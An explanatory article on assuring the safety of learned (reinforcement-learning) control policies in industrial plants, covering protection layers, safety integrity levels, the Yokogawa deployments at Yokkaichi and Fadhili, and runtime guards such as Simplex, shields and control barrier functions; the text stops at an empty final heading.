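# Safety assurance for learned control policies in industrial deployment

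## What a learned controller does and how industrial plants are kept safe

A learned control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into control actions. Engineers train it on data or in simulation instead of writing it by hand. Companies have used such policies to run a chemical distillation column and the cooling of data centres, and researchers have tried them on fusion machines and factory robots. Safety assurance means showing, before and during use, that the plant (the physical process or machine under control) stays safe enough under the policy. It combines machine learning with two older fields, control engineering and functional safety. Functional safety deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from getting hurt.

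### From sensor to valve

A chemical reactor that gives off heat can be cooled by water running through a jacket around it. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value it has to hold, and calculates a new position for the water valve. An actuator, in this case the valve's motor, moves the valve. More water flows, the temperature falls, and the sensor's next reading starts the cycle again. The 2023 guide to industrial control system security from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

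Control loops are often nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. A distributed control system (DCS) is the plant's ordinary computer control system, with its loops, displays and alarms. In a DCS, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers, which operate the valves and motors. A learned policy can be used at either level. Under direct control, it outputs an actuator command, such as opening the valve to 43 per cent. Under supervisory control, it outputs a setpoint, such as 78 degrees, and a simple controller underneath moves the valve.

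Under direct control, an error by the policy reaches the valve unless engineers add a safeguard. Under supervisory control, engineers can fix in advance the range of setpoints that the DCS will accept, and the inner loop keeps correcting small disturbances even if the policy stops. But the inner loop will also drive the plant accurately to a bad setpoint, so the protection depends on how well the range is chosen.

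Industry strongly favours the supervisory arrangement. According to Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade-magazine article, safety-critical plants rarely accept a learned policy that drives actuators directly, and most real projects use the policy to adjust the settings of a conventional controller. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used learning only to find good parameters, then used them in a tuned conventional controller. The combination performed as well as the best learned agent and was as reliable as the conventional controller. These results come only from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and conflicting goals.

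### Three ways to calculate the next move

The conventional controller in most loops is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, its output is

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

The three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, the K's. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) attributes PID's continued dominance in industry to this simple structure and to its robustness over a wide range of operating conditions.

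Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the process to choose control moves. At every cycle, a computer predicts the effects of various sequences of moves over the coming minutes or hours and picks the sequence that best meets the control objective within the stated limits. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. Engineers can write a temperature limit directly into the optimization problem. The method needs a good model and a lot of computation, and both become hard to supply when the process is strongly nonlinear or uncertain.

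Reinforcement learning moves most of that computation into training. An algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, scores the results and adjusts the policy until the expected total cost is low. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the problem as a search for the policy π that minimises

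E[ Σ φ_t(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) ]

where x_t is the state of the plant at step t, u_t is the control action and φ_t is the cost of that step, for instance setpoint error plus energy use. Safety enters as a constraint, P[x_t ∈ X_t] ≥ 1 − δ_t: at each step the state must lie inside a permitted region X_t with at least a stated probability.

Common training methods don't guarantee everything the formula requires. Bloor and colleagues point out that the usual framework for constrained learning satisfies its constraints only in expectation, which is typically not enough for engineering. A policy can respect a limit on average over a thousand runs and still violate it badly in one of them. Standard reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that the loop is stable or that the plant settles exactly on its setpoint. Control engineers expect to establish both before they switch a controller on.

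### The layers around the controller

Plant designers assume that any controller will sometimes fail, so they surround the process with protection layers, each of which can stop an accident if the others fail. The reactor above illustrates the usual order of these layers, as described in ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a vendor's introduction.

Ordinary control holds the temperature. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm sounds and the control-room operator, the person who watches and runs the plant, can cut the feed. If that fails or comes too late, the safety instrumented system closes the feed valve when the temperature crosses a preset threshold. This system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. If pressure still builds up, a relief valve opens without any software. Automation Forum's *Safety measures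 for a control system* describes the usual design, in which a spring holds the valve shut until the force of the process pressure exceeds that of the spring. After the relief valve, only dikes and emergency services remain to limit the damage.

IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, sets the rules for the safety instrumented system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the standard's 2003 text; the British regulator HSE now lists a second edition. Under the 2003 text, once the system has put the plant in a safe state, the plant must normally stay there until someone resets the system. Staff must normally also have a manual way to trigger the system, such as a stop button, that bypasses its logic. Designers must also look for common causes, which are single faults that disable two layers together. The standard gives the example of material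 that plugs both the relief valves and the safety sensors.

Protection layers work only while they are active. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* describes an accident at a plant that had several such layers. Pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. People at the site habitually bypassed safeguards to keep production moving. The accident, which did not involve machine learning, cost tens of millions of dollars.

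### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers rate a safety function that acts only when needed by its probability of failure on demand: the chance that it does not work at the moment the plant calls on it. The inverse is the risk reduction factor. A function that fails once in a hundred calls cuts the frequency of the accident by a factor of 100. IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SIL), for which O’Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, gives the ranges:

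| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and the standard advises designers to change the process or add other layers of protection before resorting to it.

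Ordinary control systems get much less credit for reducing risk. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers may credit a control system that does not itself meet the safety standards with a risk reduction factor of less than 10, partly because the same system can start the accident. They also may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. The same limits apply to a learned policy that runs inside the DCS, however well it performs.

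A policy can still make the plant less safe without altering the safety instrumented system. Suppose ordinary control fails dangerously once in eleven years, and a shutdown function at the weak end of SIL 2 fails one time in a hundred when needed. With no other protection, an accident happens about once in 1,100 years. If a learned policy runs the plant closer to the limit to improve efficiency and triggers the shutdown once a year, the same shutdown function allows an accident about once a century. If the shutdown is needed more than once a year, engineers following the standard normally switch from measuring failures per demand to measuring dangerous failures per hour, because the function has in effect become part of routine control.

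### Why usual software assurance fits a learned policy badly

These probabilities describe random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks or a relay that burns out. A programming error, by contrast, produces the same wrong output every time the same conditions arise. The IEC text classifies such failures as systematic and says that they cannot be quantified statistically. For ordinary software, engineers deal with them by writing a specification, building the code to meet it and testing the code against every requirement.

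That procedure has no starting point when the policy is learned. The developer, the organisation that trains and supplies the controller, writes a cost function and provides data or a simulator, and training determines the rest. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety from the two international standards bodies, describes machine learning as driven less by specification and more by observation of data. A tester has no document to consult on whether 43 per cent was the right valve position at two in the afternoon. The tester can instead check consequences, such as whether the temperature stayed below its limit in the runs tried. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, so those runs cover a small part of what could happen.

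A learned policy is dependable, at best, only in conditions covered by its training data. A mismatch between the conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift. Plants spend nearly all their time near normal operation, so their records contain few examples of faults such as half-blocked cooling lines or failing pumps, when a wrong action does the most harm. Adding data may not solve this problem. ISO/IEC warn that more observations of common cases can make a model fit rare but critical ones less well.

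A policy with good coverage on its first day can lose it as the plant changes. Catalysts lose activity, pipes foul, raw materials vary, and a thermometer that has come to read two degrees low misreports the temperature of a healthy reactor. Engineers call the gradual loss of accuracy drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists drift among the main risks of AI in plants. PID loops are also affected by wear and need periodic retuning, but an engineer does this by adjusting three numbers and can predict fairly well what each change will do.

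Retraining corrects drift, but the retrained policy is no longer the one that passed the tests. The operating company, which owns or runs the plant, can freeze the policy and accept that it will slowly become less suited to the plant, or let the developer update it and repeat some of the testing. A policy that keeps learning while it runs is the hardest case, because its behaviour moves steadily away from what was verified.

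According to an ISO/IEC report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Most learned policies in plants control equipment protected in this second way. A specification with requirements is planned, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's page for it, keeps the same distinction. The comment period on a draft of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026.

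### The work, the parties and four views of it

Assurance of a learned policy consists of four kinds of work. Validation collects evidence that the policy meets the plant's requirements and stays within its limits. Simulation supplies much of that evidence by running the policy against a model of the plant, where mistakes do no harm. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then in realistic set-ups with real hardware in the loop, and only then in production. Runtime monitoring checks readings and actions while the policy runs, and can switch the plant to conventional control when they cross a threshold. Human override lets a person reject an action or take over. It is strongest in advisory operation, where the policy only recommends actions and a person enters them. It is weaker in closed-loop operation, where actions go to the plant without a person entering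 them and a problem can get worse before anyone notices.

Several parties share this work. The developer trains the policy and usually runs the first simulations. An integrator may connect it to the DCS. The operating company knows the hazards and maintains the protection layers, and its control-room operators work with the controller once it is running. Independent assessors and regulators may examine the whole system. IEC 61511 specifies what has to be done but deliberately doesn't assign the tasks to particular parties, because that depends on safety planning and national law. CISA and its partners tell plant owners to agree on roles explicitly with their suppliers.

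There are four main views on where safety should come from. Many process-safety engineers would rely on protection layers that are wholly independent of the learned controller and work however badly the policy behaves. Advocates of runtime assurance would place a verified guard between the policy and the plant to replace any action that could lead to harm, often with one from a simpler, trusted backup controller. Others would use proof or testing to show that the policy itself is safe enough to release. A fourth group favors the safety case, a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would have the developer and the operating company keep that argument up to date for as long as the system runs.

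Many plants combine these approaches. How much a plant can rely on each one depends on questions that are partly empirical. How well can a simulator substitute for the plant? When the policy fails, is there a safe fallback, and can the plant reach it in time? Can a control-room operator who has watched the policy run well for months take over from it in minutes? Which duties belong to the developer and which to the operating company? How much effort does all of this take compared with training the policy?

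## The case for keeping safety independent of the learned controller

Many process-safety engineers assume that a learned policy will eventually take the worst action available to it, and ask whether that action would harm the plant. If separate safeguards catch every dangerous action, the policy only has to be useful, and engineers need not prove anything about its inner workings.

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, defends this view at length in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. Koelemij writes that process safety starts from the assumption that "every actor can eventually be wrong", whether a person, a sensor or software. A runaway reaction can follow the same physical path whatever set it off, so a safeguard that responds to pressure needs no information about the cause. Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and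 coordinate, but would give it no means of changing trip settings, rewriting shutdown logic or bypassing a safeguard.

Independent safeguards are attractive in practice because they are simple. A shutdown function that closes a feed valve at a fixed temperature has a one-line specification, and a technician can test it with a simulated reading. The function also stays the same when the developer retrains the policy, so the operating company doesn't have to requalify its shutdown system after an update. ISO/IEC's technical report distinguishes between conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment and AI inside the safety function. Advocates of independence accept the first arrangement and reject the second, which Koelemij calls "extremely difficult to justify and potentially dangerous".

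### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The main industrial example is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for which the automation vendor Yokogawa supplied the learned policy. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Much of the detail comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 trade-magazine article that Yokogawa sponsored. Most of the rest comes from Yokogawa itself, so the results below are the two companies' own claims.

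The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to maintain product quality, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the task with the DCS and with advanced process control, a model-based method that sends setpoints to PID loops. Control-room operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

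ENEOS Materials picked the column because it didn't want to replace conventional control where that already worked well. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, explained this in a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, as Control Global reported. The choice also meant that the policy would move only two valves.

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and used it to train the policy with FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers then reviewed the policy's actions, its safety and the energy it might save. When they found its behaviour hard to explain or the energy savings unclear, they sent it back for more training.

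Six months of advisory operation followed. Control-room operators looked at each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the valve setting into the DCS. On 17 January 2022 the team closed the loop. The policy ran the two valves for 840 hours, until 21 February, with no manual takeovers or off-spec product.

The policy controlled the plant directly, which operators of safety-critical plants rarely accept, so the safeguards around it were important. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs. The existing DCS alarms, interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action under set conditions) and other safety systems stayed active, and staff could stop the policy and return to conventional operation. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. In a footnote to its announcement of the test, Yokogawa adds that the plant's DCS, CENTUM VP, has its own interlocks and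 connects to safety instrumented, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas systems.

Confidence in these safeguards seems to have mattered more to the plant than confidence in the algorithm. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall having no worries because they had safety instrumentation and could "simply stop the AI". But during the 35 days, several control-room operators telephoned to ask whether they could switch the policy off because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the company reassured them by relying on the existing interlocks and building the policy into the DCS they already used. Yokogawa also checked the policy against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability.

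After a maintenance shutdown, the policy resumed control and ran for about a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control, though a footnote limits that figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The companies announced formal adoption on 30 March 2023, and by 2026 Sakura had reported more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model.

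More than one version of the policy produced that record. According to Yokogawa's customer story, a new and more stable version took over in April 2022, but according to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after plant modifications during a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The discrepancy is minor for an engineer who relies on independent safeguards, because the interlocks do the same job whichever version is running.

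Yokogawa (2022) concluded from the 35-day test that reinforcement learning can be applied safely in a real plant. The test is weaker evidence for the safeguards than for the policy, because a controller that keeps the column near its target level rarely triggers the interlocks. Showing that they would have worked requires testing them directly. Neither Control Global nor the customer story gives trip values or a failure probability for any of the interlocks.

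### A gas plant and a standard product

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a more hazardous process. In October 2025, it announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The unit uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. In early results, it used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

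The announcement describes the safeguards briefly. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and validity, and then connected them to CENTUM VP so that the plant's existing safety functions would cover them. The agents took over the unit in three phases, section by section. The announcement mentions neither an advisory stage nor rule-based limits on the agents' outputs, the two measures that applied most directly to the policy at Yokkaichi. The plant may therefore depend more on its existing safety functions, at a unit where the agents control the core process instead of two valves.

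On 17 November 2026 Yokogawa announced that learned control would become a standard function of its DCS in CENTUM R7.02, which went on sale two days later. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) describes how the function works, though AI agents write that French news site and no person checks its articles before publication. An "AI control block" runs inside the field controller, the device that executes the ordinary loops. Control-room operators monitor the block from their usual workstation, as they would a PID loop, and the operating company evaluates each model before start-up. The interlocks mentioned in the article belong to the Yokkaichi plant, so a buyer of R7.02 would still need its own.

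Placing the block in the field controller makes it easier to install and brings it closer to the safeguards. If a plant has programmed some of its interlocks into the same device, a single hardware fault can disable both the policy and those interlocks. The safety instrumented system is then the first clearly separate automatic layer. Yokogawa sells one, ProSafe-RS, as a distinct product, but also offers it integrated with its control system. Yokogawa (2026) announced a joint cybersecurity certification for the integrated system in April. A plant that buys both has to check whether a fault or an intruder could reach both through any network or engineering tool they share.

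European law may give companies another reason to keep the layers separate. Le Fil IA reports that, since an amendment adopted in July 2026, the EU's AI Act no longer treats a system that only optimises or automates as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a block that moves valves is a safety component would depend on each site's risk analysis, and the independent layers would presumably be a major factor in that analysis.

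### Multiplying the layers

There are two reasons for six months of advisory operation even if the safeguards are sufficient. One is commercial, since a safeguard often prevents an accident by stopping production. The other comes from the calculation engineers use to decide whether a plant has enough protection.

Layer-of-protection analysis starts from an event that could lead to an accident, such as a control fault that lets pressure rise. Engineers estimate how often it happens and multiply by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

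F = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Here F is the number of accidents a year, f is the number of upsets a year, and each p is one layer's probability of failure on demand. If F is higher than the company will tolerate, the company adds a layer, strengthens one or makes upsets rarer.

Suppose the pressure rises too high once in ten years under ordinary control. The control-room operator misses the alarm or responds too late one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails to shut the plant down one time in a hundred. Accidents then happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The table shows what happens when a learned policy takes over and causes one upset a year. The numbers are illustrative.

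| Situation | Upsets per year | Alarm response fails | Safety system fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learned policy, one upset a year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Same policy, alarm lost as well | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Same policy, stronger safety system | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The policy makes the accident ten times as likely, even though every safeguard works as before. To bring the likelihood back to its original level, the company needs a shutdown function that fails one time in a thousand. That means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which usually requires duplicate sensors and valves and more testing.

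The lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets engineers assume for ordinary control is about one in eleven years, or 0.088 upsets a year. The 0.1 in the table is already close to that limit. Engineers would still have to use 0.088 in the calculation for a policy that upset the plant only once a century.

The risk reduction factor for an alarm that runs through the DCS must likewise stay below 10, so a failure probability of 0.1 is, strictly, slightly too low. Using it also assumes that someone is ready to act. If one DCS failure both upsets the process and silences the alarm, the third row applies and the accident rate is a hundred times the original.

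Under these rules, an excellent policy earns almost no credit for safety, while a poor one raises the accident rate in proportion to the upsets it causes. The claim that the policy "need only be useful" therefore holds only if the policy upsets the plant no more often than the analysis assumes.

Operating experience is a slow way to show that a policy meets this condition. If upsets occur at random and at a constant rate, T years without an upset rule out only rates above about 3/T a year, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound for the 840 hours at Yokkaichi is 31 upsets a year. Four years without an upset would lower it to 0.75, still more than seven times the 0.1 in the first row, and reaching 0.1 would take 30 years. This does not suggest that the policy at Yokkaichi is bad. Manual control, with its 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year, may well have caused more upsets.

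An operating company can learn faster by counting alarms. In the second row of the table, the policy sets off an alarm about once a year, a shutdown about once in ten years and an accident about once in a thousand years. Engineers who log every alarm could find out within a few years that the policy is far worse than they assumed, and the other layers would probably have prevented an accident in the meantime.

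### Where the layers can fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and shared sensors are a common reason they don't. Suppose a single instrument measures the level in a vessel for the policy, the alarm and the shutdown function. If it sticks at a low reading, the policy lets in more liquid to correct a shortage that doesn't exist, the alarm doesn't sound, and the shutdown function doesn't act. If this happens once a century, the vessel overfills about once a century, a hundred times the rate in the first row, even if all the other equipment works perfectly.

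Process-safety engineers give the safety system its own sensors, preferably of a different type, so that one faulty instrument does not mislead both it and the controller. This practice long predates machine learning and works equally well for a learned policy, but it is harder to apply consistently. A PID loop typically reads one measurement, while a learned policy may read dozens, so more faulty instruments can mislead it and one of them is more likely to also serve a shutdown function. Engineers have to trace every input to find any such overlap.

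Koelemij also warns that someone may falsify the readings on purpose. A policy given manipulated or outdated data can make decisions that fit the data but endanger the plant. Separate sensors protect against this only if the attacker can't reach them too. Koelemij therefore asks for separation between the systems that optimise, control and protect the plant, not just a second instrument on the vessel.

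### Hazards that nobody listed

Engineers design protection layers against accidents they have thought of. Before a plant starts up, a team goes through it section by section, asks what could go wrong and assigns safeguards against each hazard it identifies. The team thinks of these hazards based on how people and conventional controllers behave. A learned policy may behave differently, which the staff at Yokkaichi see as a benefit. They told Yokogawa that the policy sometimes makes valve movements no human would think of, that it can work both valves at once where a person can't, and that they learn from watching it.

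Independent safety trips cover most of the danger from a learned policy's unfamiliar behaviour. If an unfamiliar sequence of valve movements drives up the pressure, the pressure trip acts as it would for a familiar one. The trips do not protect against harm that no instrument measures. For instance, a policy might save energy by heating and cooling a pipe many times a day. The metal would slowly crack even though every temperature stayed within its limits, and there would be no trip for the number of cycles because no earlier controller behaved that way.

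The remedy is to repeat the hazard study for the learned policy and ask what the worst sequence of permitted actions could do, however unlikely it seems. Koelemij similarly asks what the AI can change, under which conditions, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical effect. These questions become harder to answer as the policy controls more equipment. If each valve has ten possible positions, two valves have 100 combinations, which engineers could examine in full, but ten valves have ten billion, even before counting the different orders in which they could move. The approach is therefore more practical for the Yokkaichi column than for a policy that runs a whole unit.

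### Harm within every limit

A learned policy can also make an accident more likely while staying within every limit. In one hypothetical reactor, the safety system trips at 100 degrees. Staff used to run the reactor at 80, but the learned policy runs it at 95 because the yield is better. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by two degrees a minute, the control-room operator has two and a half minutes before the trip, down from ten. If a person needs five minutes to find and correct the fault, the alarm no longer works as a layer of protection. Its failure probability rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and accidents become nearly ten times as frequent.

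Engineers can often prevent this with a tighter limit. If they cap the temperature at 90 degrees, the control-room operator regains the five minutes. The plant loses some of the extra yield, and how much it loses depends on where the policy's benefit comes from. A policy whose benefit comes entirely from running near a danger point would lose most of it. At Yokkaichi, the companies attribute the steam saving to better use of waste heat, with the level held within 5 per cent of its target, so the policy doesn't appear to have saved steam by running closer to a danger point.

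A fixed cap is less effective against a combination of moves. Koelemij warns of small changes, each plausible by itself, that together use up the plant's safety margin, and sees them as a likely method for an attacker trying to avoid triggering a trip. The final shutdown still protects the plant if the combination leads to a hazard it covers. By then, though, the earlier layers may not have had enough time to act, leaving the plant dependent on one safeguard instead of the two counted in the analysis.

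To catch such a combination earlier, the safeguard needs a rule that depends on the state of the process, because a valve position that is harmless in a half-empty vessel may be dangerous in a full one. The safeguard then has to predict the effect of an action, which requires a model of the plant. It can still be separate from the policy, but it is no longer a one-line specification that a technician can test with a simulated reading.

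## The case for a verified guard between the policy and the plant

Advocates of runtime assurance put this kind of predictive safeguard directly in the control loop, as a guard that lets the policy's harmless actions through and replaces the rest. Engineers then have to verify only the guard, which may consist of a few inequalities and a simple backup controller, and not the policy's large network.

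Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the guard gets no harder when the policy becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification after the developer retrains the policy. A fixed trip has the same advantage, but it usually stops production, whereas a guard can correct one action and let the policy continue. However, the guard requires a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guard should add to engineers' confidence in the policy, not substitute for it.

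### The Simplex architecture

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to Lui Sha and colleagues, who proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. In this architecture, an untrusted controller, here the learned policy, normally runs the plant. A backup controller, simple enough to analyse with ordinary control theory, stands by. A decision module chooses at every step which controller's output reaches the actuators.

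The module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. The states in which the backup can do this form the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but can no longer brake in time.

The safety proof assumes that the plant starts inside the recoverable set. The module lets the policy act only if the plant will still be inside the set one step later. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition the backup keeps the plant inside. The plant therefore never leaves the set, whatever the policy proposes.

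### A guard on a tank

Suppose the liquid in a tank must not rise above 300 cm. The level rises fastest, at 2 cm per second, when the inlet valve is fully open and the outlet is blocked. The guard reads the level once a second. Its backup controller can only shut the inlet valve, which closes at a steady rate over 10 seconds.

The level may be just short of the guard's threshold at one check, so the policy can keep the valve open for another second and add 2 cm. The valve then starts to close. The inflow falls evenly from full to nothing, so on average the level rises at half its top speed, 1 cm per second, for 10 seconds. The margin is

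2 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 10 = 12 cm

and the guard must start closing the valve at 288 cm.

The guard has to check whether the predicted state is in the recoverable set, not just whether the tank will overflow. Suppose it switched only when it predicted that the policy's next action would overfill the tank. With the valve fully open, it would wait until less than 2 cm remained. The closing valve would then let in another 10 cm, and the tank would overflow by at least 8 cm. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes this strategy as popular and proves with a three-state example that it can fail. Predicting further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because in another plant the point of no return may come even earlier.

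Engineers can work out the recoverable set on paper for the tank, but often not for a plant with many interacting variables. For such a plant, the guard can test one state at a time. At each cycle, it simulates the backup from the predicted state and checks that the plant stays within its limits until it reaches a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. This takes more computing power while the plant runs. The forecast also becomes less accurate the longer the backup takes to reach that region, and some plants have no such region close by.

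Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that allow even the backup controller to be unverified. An untrusted program proposes escape routes, and the guard checks each one. If the program fails to find a new route, the plant follows the last one that passed.

### Shields

Computer scientists developed a second design, the shield, which works on discrete states and actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how to build one.

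Engineers first write a model that gives, for every state and action, all the states that could follow. They mark the unsafe states. An algorithm then works backwards, marking any state where every action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. In every unmarked state, at least one action keeps the plant among the unmarked states, however the environment behaves. The shield permits only those actions.

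A guard, or shield, can intervene before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, and the policy picks the best of them. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-shield checks the action the policy has picked and replaces it if necessary, which makes it easier to add to an existing policy.

If the model is right, this kind of shield gives an absolute guarantee. But it can be too strict to use. If a valve might stick at any moment, for example, there may be no action that is safe in every case. Engineers can instead add probabilities to the model. The shield then permits an action if the plant can still be controlled afterwards so that the chance of an accident within a set number of steps stays below a limit, such as 3 per cent.

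The probabilistic guarantee is only that a low-risk course remains open after each permitted action. The policy doesn't have to take it. In the ACM article's example, the limit is 10 per cent over four steps. A policy can take a certain risky action once and stay within the limit, but the shield permits that action at every step, so a policy that keeps taking it exceeds the limit. An operating company therefore can't infer a yearly accident rate from the shield's threshold.

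The number of states is the other difficulty. A model of the tank with levels in steps of 1 cm and valve positions in steps of a tenth has about 3,300 states. A process with ten variables, each divided into 100 steps, has 10²⁰. According to the ACM article, the best current methods handle billions, or about 10⁹. Engineers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, which sometimes shrinks a model enormously, but a reactor's temperature, pressure and composition all affect safety.

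### Control barrier functions

A third design corrects the policy's action by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The guard then limits how fast h may fall. If the plant's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the action u, the condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

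The first term is the rate at which h would change if u were zero, and the second is the action's contribution. The function α is zero at the edge and grows with h, so the inequality allows h to fall quickly far from the edge but not to fall at all at the edge, which prevents the plant from crossing it. At each step, the guard solves a small optimization problem to find the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the inequality.

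In the tank, let d be the distance to the limit in centimetres, a the fraction by which the valve is open, and u the change in that fraction per second, at most 0.1 either way. A valve that is open by a takes 10a seconds to shut, during which the level rises by 10a² cm. The safe set is therefore h = d − 10a² ≥ 0. With α(h) = 0.2h, the condition becomes

−2a − 20a · u + 0.2 (d − 10a²) ≥ 0

Suppose the valve is half open and the policy commands it to open further at 8 per cent per second. At 10 cm below the limit, the guard allows only 5 per cent per second. At 6 cm, the valve must close at 3 per cent per second or faster. At 2.5 cm, it must close at full speed. The calculation assumes the guard acts continuously, so a guard that checks once a second needs extra margin.

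The method requires equations for the plant and a function h for which a permissible action always exists. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large safe set of this kind as the key challenge, and they recommend keeping a backup controller in case the optimization finds no solution.

| Design | What engineers must supply | Response to an unsafe action | Guarantee if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
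| Switching | A backup controller and its recoverable set, or a simulation that runs within each cycle | The backup takes over | The plant stays in the recoverable set |
| Shield | A list of states, actions and possible outcomes, with the unsafe states marked | The shield removes or replaces the action | The plant never reaches an unsafe state; with probabilities, a low-risk course always remains open |
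| Control barrier function | Equations for the plant and a function h | The guard changes the action as little as possible | h never becomes negative |

### The precedent in fighter aircraft

The best-known guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in 2014 and which protects aircraft from their pilots' errors. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

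Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path of its one recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. This check does not depend on how the pilot got into the dive, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

Hobbs and colleagues, who tell this story, also list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The order matters because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore asked how late a recovery could start. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if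 it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Plant staff also disable safeguards that cause trouble, as they did with the leaking relief valves.

Auto GCAS stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a trained pilot is usually still flying. That design doesn't carry over well to a plant, where it would give an unverified policy unchecked control exactly when the instruments were faulty. A plant's backup should normally take over whenever the guard can't function.

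### Handing control back and retraining

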